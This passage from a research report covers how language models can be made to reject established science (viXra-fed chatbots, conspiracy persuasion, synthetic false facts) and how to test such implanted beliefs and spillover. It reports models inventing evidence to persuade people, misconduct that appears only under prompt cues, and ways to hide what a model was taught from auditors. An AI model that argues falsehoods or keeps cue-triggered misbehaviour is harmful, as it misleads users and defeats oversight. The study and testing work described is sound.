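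One chatbot covered gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that the LIGO observatory first detected in 2015. The other covered the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure it but don't know why it has that value. For each chatbot, a physicist spent about ten hours choosing ten papers from viXra, an online archive for work outside the mainstream. Each chatbot was instructed to treat its papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream research, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra.

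Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten for correctness. On six questions about gravitational waves, the standard ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the altered version 1.4. On the fine-structure constant, the standard model scored between 6 and 10 on every question, while the altered version mostly scored 0. The team members who were not physicists could not have told the good answers from the bad without help.

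The gravitational wave chatbot accepted that LIGO had detected real signals, but explained them as oscillations of the gravitational field or the quantum vacuum instead of distortions of spacetime. The papers had supplied a different interpretation of the same measurements, so the chatbot could set aside the accepted theory and still discuss the data.

The other chatbot was less coherent. When the physicists asked whether a formula could give the fine-structure constant, it replied that several could, using combinations of π, e, the golden ratio and other numbers. It also endorsed two other origins for the constant, the structure of crystals and the packing of spheres. Its ten papers were by writers with different theories, so they gave it rival answers. The biology documents in *Deep Ignorance* were likewise falsified separately, so they gave a model no single false account to learn.

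The experiment can't separate the effect of the papers from that of the instructions, because Collins and colleagues did not report testing either one alone. The instructions probably account for much of the effect. When Zahraei and colleagues asked models only to summarise documents, the models often softened or reversed claims they rejected, whereas the chatbots in this experiment were told to treat the papers as authoritative. The physicists who chose the papers also wrote the questions and knew what a viXra answer would look like, so the marking was at best weakly blind. This seems unlikely to have changed the result, because the scores were so far apart.

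Each chatbot answered questions only about its own subject. A user might ask the gravitational wave chatbot about black holes, the expansion of the universe or satellite navigation, all of which depend on the same theory of gravity. It is unknown whether the chatbot would give the standard answer, extend the fringe theory or do both in one conversation. Because the weights had not changed, the model retained the mainstream account. The change is also easy to contain, since a new chat without the papers and instructions would bring back the ordinary GPT-5.1.

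Collins and colleagues also found that unaltered models can miss problems in physics that they could probably explain if asked. The researchers asked a range of models to write up an invented LIGO detection of a neutron star of 10 solar masses orbiting a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Only one or two pointed out that neutron stars can't be that heavy, and none pointed out that LIGO could not have identified such a pair. So an altered chatbot's failure to object to a false premise is weak evidence that it has lost the relevant knowledge.

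### Arguing for conspiracy theories on instruction

Developers can also instruct a model to argue for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how well this persuades people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it.

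The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards, changed belief by similar amounts, raising it by 11.9 points or lowering it by 12.9. It argued for the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards.

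In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues also instructed the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while arguing against the theories worked about as well as before. The share of clearly false claims in the model's case for a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of the conversations, the model no longer argued for the theory, and often argued against it while laying out the facts.

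GPT-4o could therefore identify its own false claims fairly well, even while arguing for a conspiracy. It was playing a role rather than expressing a belief, and one sentence in the prompt was enough to weaken that role. A developer who used only instructions to make a chatbot reject vaccine research would face the same problem, since any competing instruction to be accurate might partly undo the effect.

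The accuracy instruction did not make the model harmless, since belief in the false theory still rose by about five points in the conversations with the most accurate claims. The model used true facts that made the theory look plausible and left out the context. Checking each statement separately would not catch this. The supplement advertisements in Graham and colleagues' study worked in a similar way.

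The fourth experiment compared four newer models. All of them had permission to invent evidence, and none had the accuracy instruction. These are the results when the instruction was to argue for the theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Claims that were false | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
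| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and people believed the theory less afterward. Claude made about half as many false claims as Grok or Gemini but was at least as persuasive, so a model's rate of false statements is a poor predictor of how much it can mislead people.

In the first experiment, conversations in favour of a theory increased participants' belief in it, but after a second conversation exposed the false claims, belief fell to about six points below where it had started. Participants were also more cautious in public than in private. Arguing against a theory changed what they said they would post on social media much more than arguing for it did.

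Exploratory analyses of the first experiment also found some spillover among the human participants, as those whom the model had persuaded of one conspiracy theory became more willing to believe others it had never mentioned. A chatbot that casts doubt only on vaccines could therefore still make its users more suspicious of other established findings.

### Rules on established evidence

The main developers have published rules that would discourage a model from setting aside well-supported science. Under the constitution Anthropic released in January 2026, its Claude models should be reticent on questions where informed people disagree over values or ambiguous evidence, but should avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should by default take an objective point of view and consider how much support each position has. In the United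 States, an executive order of July 2025 requires language models bought by federal agencies to be "truth-seeking", meaning they should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order does not settle who decides when reliable information is contradictory, so officials who disagree about whether climate science is settled could cite the same wording to ask a supplier for opposite answers.

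## How to test that the change is real and stays in its domain

A developer who has trained a model to reject one body of research needs to know whether the model believes the new view or only states it, and whether anything else has changed. A model that is only playing a part can pass most tests of belief, and most tests for spillover can miss it because they don't include the questions that would reveal it.

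### What different measures of belief detect

When Wang and colleagues introduced SDF, they measured belief with multiple-choice questions that left out the true answer, multiple-choice questions that included it, open questions, and a comparison in which the model read both accounts and reasoned about which was right.

An informal replication showed that a model can pass these four tests by pretending. Llama 3.3 70B was trained on 10,000 invented documents to implant the false claim that honey spoils quickly, and it scored between about 50% and 80% on the four measures. The original model scored 100% on all of them when a system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true. It still scored nearly 100% when also warned that it had just been trained on something false.

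This problem counts against the tests even though nobody tells an ordinary model to pretend. Developers also use the tests to choose between training methods, and a method that works as a hidden instruction to pretend would score highest.

Every common measure has some weakness of this kind:

| Measure | What a high score suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers | The model states the claim and uses it | Obedience or role-play |
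| Multiple choice | It rates the false answer above the true one | Clues in the wording, especially if the true answer is missing |
| Comparing both accounts | It prefers the false account after reasoning | Role-play |
| Debate | It keeps the claim under challenge | Stubbornness on every subject |
| Truth probe | Its activations resemble those for true statements | Acceptance of whatever the prompt asserts |
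| Later training | It learns from new data as a believer would | Other effects of the same documents |

The measures can give conflicting results because a model may use a claim in one task and reject it in another, as happened with the inverse cube law. This doesn't prove that the training failed, because ordinary beliefs also vary with context. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that researchers have to check an implanted belief in essentially the same way as any other belief. A developer should therefore run the same tests on some true facts the model learned in pretraining, to see how consistent its ordinary beliefs are.

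One way to detect role-play is to make the false answer harmful, because developers train models to avoid causing harm. The honey replication tested this with a second false claim, that bleach is a good sports drink, using questions in which the user clearly planned to drink it undiluted. Neither the trained model nor the pretending one often endorsed the plan. But the trained model had not learned the claim well, perhaps because the documents contradicted themselves, so the result is weak evidence about whether the test works.

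A claim that is harmless by itself would be easier to teach. A developer could train a model to believe that a certain metal stays cool in an oven, then ask whether it's safe to lift a pan made of it with bare hands. An answer of "yes" wouldn't be conclusive evidence that the model believes the claim, because models sometimes give harmful answers in scenarios they have recognised as fictional.

The hardest test so far is how the model responds to further training. *Shallow Beliefs* suggests using this to measure how deep a belief is, because its model passed the other tests of belief but still became misaligned when it learned to reward hack.

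Anyone comparing two models should also report how many answers were unclear, including refusals, because belief rates that leave these out can hide a difference between the models. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, the original model declined to answer open questions on events after the knowledge cutoff about 50% of the time, compared with 20% after training.

### Sorting consequences from damage

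A change outside the target domain may follow from the false claim, or it may be damage. The developer has to decide before training which changes would count as consequences of the claim, because afterwards almost any change can be explained as one.

Suppose the developer's description of the false world is that trials of vaccines are unreliable because the manufacturers hid bad results, and that this happened in no other field. For each test question, the developer can ask how a well-informed person who accepted this description would answer:

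| Question | Should the answer change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines leave lasting immune memory? | Yes | Much of the evidence comes from vaccine trials |
| Does catching measles leave lasting immune memory? | No | The evidence comes from people who had the disease |
| What antibody level protects against hepatitis B? | Unclear | The usual threshold comes partly from vaccine studies |
| Have good medical journals published trials with hidden results? | Yes, if the original model doubted it | The description implies that they have |
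| Is a well-run heart trial in such a journal good evidence? | No | The description excludes other fields |
| Why would an engine overheat after a coolant change? | No | Nothing connects it to vaccines |

Immunology and journal quality each include both linked and unlinked questions, so a developer can't label a whole subject as one or the other. The answer about the heart trial depends on the last part of the description. Without it, a model that trusted the journal less on heart disease might be reasoning correctly, like the reader in the earlier calculation, though the developer would still regard the lower trust as spillover.

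Some questions have no agreed answer. Hase and colleagues imagine telling a model that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate and asking how likely it is to be venomous. Experts could reasonably disagree, and if they split into two camps, the average of their answers would represent neither. Questions without an agreed answer, like the one about hepatitis B, are best scored separately or left out.

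The original model can help separate consequences of the change from damage. With the description in its prompt, it will work out many of the consequences, as the models in Cohen and colleagues' study did when a question began with "Imagine that". If the trained model changes an answer that the prompted model does not, the change is probably damage. This is only a rough guide, since the prompted model may reason badly or exaggerate the role it was given.

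*What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a small experiment of this kind. The experiment used a truth probe to measure a model's confidence in four kinds of statements: the implanted claim, statements that the claim made more likely, the negations of those statements, and unrelated statements, such as that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. For a claim about a new dwarf planet, one of the statements made more likely was that schools had updated their science curricula.

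In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training on false baking advice raised confidence in the false claim by 0.38 but changed confidence in linked statements by only −0.02. In a 3-billion-parameter model, confidence in the linked statements rose by 0.27, but confidence in unrelated statements changed too. So the change was better contained in the larger model partly because it extended less to the claim's consequences.

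The negations provide a further check, because confidence in a statement and in its negation should add up to 1. For the linked baking statements in the smaller model, the two averages added up to 0.88 before training and 1.09 afterwards. Part of the apparent belief may therefore have come from the model accepting statements of any kind more readily, or from an error in the probe.

### Damage in unexpected places

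Tests built from a list of related facts can miss damage elsewhere. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) attributes some side effects to overlap between facts in a model's internal representations, and tests about the edited subject often miss these side effects.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, searched more widely. They built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, in which two facts are neighbours if they share a person, place or thing. They then fine-tuned models on false replacements, such as Lyon as the capital of France, and tested other facts up to five steps away. At each distance d they calculated

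flip rate = F_d / C_d,

where C_d is the number of facts the model answered correctly before training and F_d is the number of those it then got wrong. Without any added protection, the flip rate for Qwen3.5-9B was 93.9% at one step and still 74.6% at five.

Rates this high may not be entirely due to lost knowledge. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted name, so the model could also have been marked wrong for phrasing its answers differently. Comparing the model with a copy trained on true statements in the same format would show how much of the damage came from the falsehoods.

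Facts whose answers appear in many other facts were more likely to flip, so a test for spillover should include well-known facts. When Zhang and colleagues penalised changes to the model's answers on a small set of such facts during training, the average flip rate fell from 79.8% to 68.0%. The protected facts can't also serve as test questions, because the model would do well on them even if other facts flipped.

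### Misconduct that needs a cue

A model can also behave well on every general question but badly when something in the prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They found it after training on poisoned fish recipes, and again after training on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations.

GPT-4o trained on a data mix with 20% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, 22.3% of its answers to the same questions were misaligned. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 31.2%. The questions had nothing to do with code, so the cue brought back misconduct beyond bad programming.

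The usual fixes did not remove all of the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct. The resulting model did about as well as the original on TruthfulQA, and 0.1% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, which is low but still several times higher than without it.

They also returned to Betley and colleagues' control, in which users openly asked for insecure code to use in teaching. GPT-4.1 behaved well on the ordinary questions after this training, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

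Another of their experiments is close to training a model to make an exception for one subject. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt telling it to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. Misalignment still spread beyond trivia. With that prompt in place, 11.6% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if another model had written them. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's wrong answers in a similar experiment, including the reasoning behind those answers lowered the rate.

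Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes how a model tends to behave both in general and in particular contexts, and that mixing in good data mainly corrects the general tendencies. Good answers to general questions therefore show only that the model behaves well when the prompt doesn't cue one of those contexts.

A developer who made the training data can guess at the cues. For a vaccine model, the cues might include a child's clinic appointment, the format of the training conversations, or a question about side effects. Guessing is much harder for an outside auditor who has never seen the data, because the cues can be odd. In one experiment, a system prompt that meant the opposite of the one used in training also brought back the unwanted behaviour.

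### Reading the subject from the activations

An auditor with access to the weights may be able to find the subject first. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes how to do this using text that has nothing to do with it:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts, and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each.
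2. At each position j, average the difference between the two models, δ_j = mean(h_j,fine-tuned − h_j,original).
3. Insert this average into the model while it processes a neutral prompt, and see which words become likely. Also add it to the activations while the model answers ordinary requests, which pushes the answers towards the training subject.
4. Give the results to another model, which can question both versions before it describes what the fine-tuning was about.

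The researchers tried this on 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts through SDF, including a false story about a drug approval. With the activation results and five questions, GPT-5 identified at least the general subject for 91% of the models. Without the activation results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. It recovered much of the detail for 30% of the models with the activation results and 1% without them.

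The trace seems to be a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about drug approval, the model can reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time. Removing the trace made three small models worse at predicting the training documents, but made two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

This is a problem for safety researchers who use such models as stand-ins for models that acquired a false belief naturally. For example, a lie detector tested on a model with an implanted belief about a drug might seem to work because it detects the constant trace of the drug, which a naturally trained model wouldn't have. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

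Mixing in unrelated text makes the stand-ins more realistic. With equal amounts of web text and invented documents, as Slocum and colleagues used, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the researchers can't rule out other differences that their method doesn't detect. Someone who wants to hide what they have taught a model could also mix in unrelated text.

### Worn-out tests and fallible judges

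A test becomes less informative once a developer has trained a model to pass it, because the model may learn to pass without holding the belief. Choosing a method by its test score also makes the test less informative, though to a lesser degree. Slocum and colleagues chose the system prompt for each claim by how well it did when the model compared the two accounts, so that score probably overstates slightly how well prompting works. A developer can address both problems by holding back some questions, and preferably a whole kind of test, until the training method is final.

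Capable models may also recognise a test of belief and give the expected answer. For a stricter test, a developer could train the model to find the falsehoods as well as it can. The developer could implant 100 false facts, train the model to tell 50 of them from true ones, and see whether it can then identify the other 50. Success would mean that the model could still tell implanted facts from true ones, though it might be relying on a quirk of the invented documents, as the adversarial probe partly did.

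Most of these experiments also rely on a language model to grade the answers. Slocum and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 both to argue against the implanted claims and to judge which side the answers supported. In the activation study, replacing the grader with models from other companies made no clear difference. This eases the concern about chance errors, but the graders could still make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. A grader that consistently endorses vaccines might misread an answer that rejects them, just as models sometimes reversed such claims when summarising documents.

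Comparing two models removes some of a judge's error. If the judge catches a fraction a of the answers that reject the evidence, and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, then

measured change = (a − f) × real change.

With a = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a real rise of 12 percentage points would appear as a rise of 10.2 points. This calculation holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, and a judge may mistake a chatty answer for a credulous one. To check for this, people should mark a sample of answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them.

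### A worked test plan

The following plan is an example with invented numbers. A developer has trained two models, A and B, to reject vaccine research. The developer has also trained a control copy on the same amount of text in the same style, but with accurate content, so that changes caused by style or by training in general aren't mistaken for spillover.

The developer writes 200 questions for each of four groups. Outside the target domain, the score uses only questions whose answers should stay the same. Questions whose answers should change go into a separate test of belief depth, along with practical tasks and debates. The table gives the percentage of answers that reject or ignore established evidence:

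| Group | Example | Control | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | Do vaccine trials show that the measles vaccine is safe? | 3 | 83 | 88 |
| Linked to it | Does catching measles leave lasting immunity? | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| Sharing its sources | Does this journal's heart trial support the drug? | 5 | 9 | 47 |
| Unrelated | Why is this engine overheating? | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Subtracting the control gives changes of 80, 12, 4 and 1 points for model A, and 85, 20, 42 and 0 for model B. A simple figure for selectivity is

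selectivity = 1 − (largest change outside the domain / change inside it).

Model A scores 1 − 12/80 = 0.85 and model B scores 1 − 42/85 ≈ 0.51. If the developer had asked only about engines, B would have scored 1.00 and A would have scored 0.99. The formula uses the largest outside change because an average would let good results on engine repair hide the damage to heart research.

The developer should then repeat the outside questions with cues from the training data added. Suppose that mentioning a child's vaccination appointment raises model A's rate on heart trials from 9% to 35%, while the control stays at 5%. The largest outside change is now 30 points, and A's selectivity falls to about 0.63.

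Samples of this size can't reliably detect small differences. Model A's 12-point change on linked questions has a margin of error of about six points, and its 1-point change on engines could easily be due to chance. Results can also vary between training runs, so the developer should train several copies of each model. The score can't be interpreted without the change inside the domain, because a model that moved 10 points on vaccines and 1 point elsewhere would score 0.90, better than A, even though it had barely learned to reject vaccine research.
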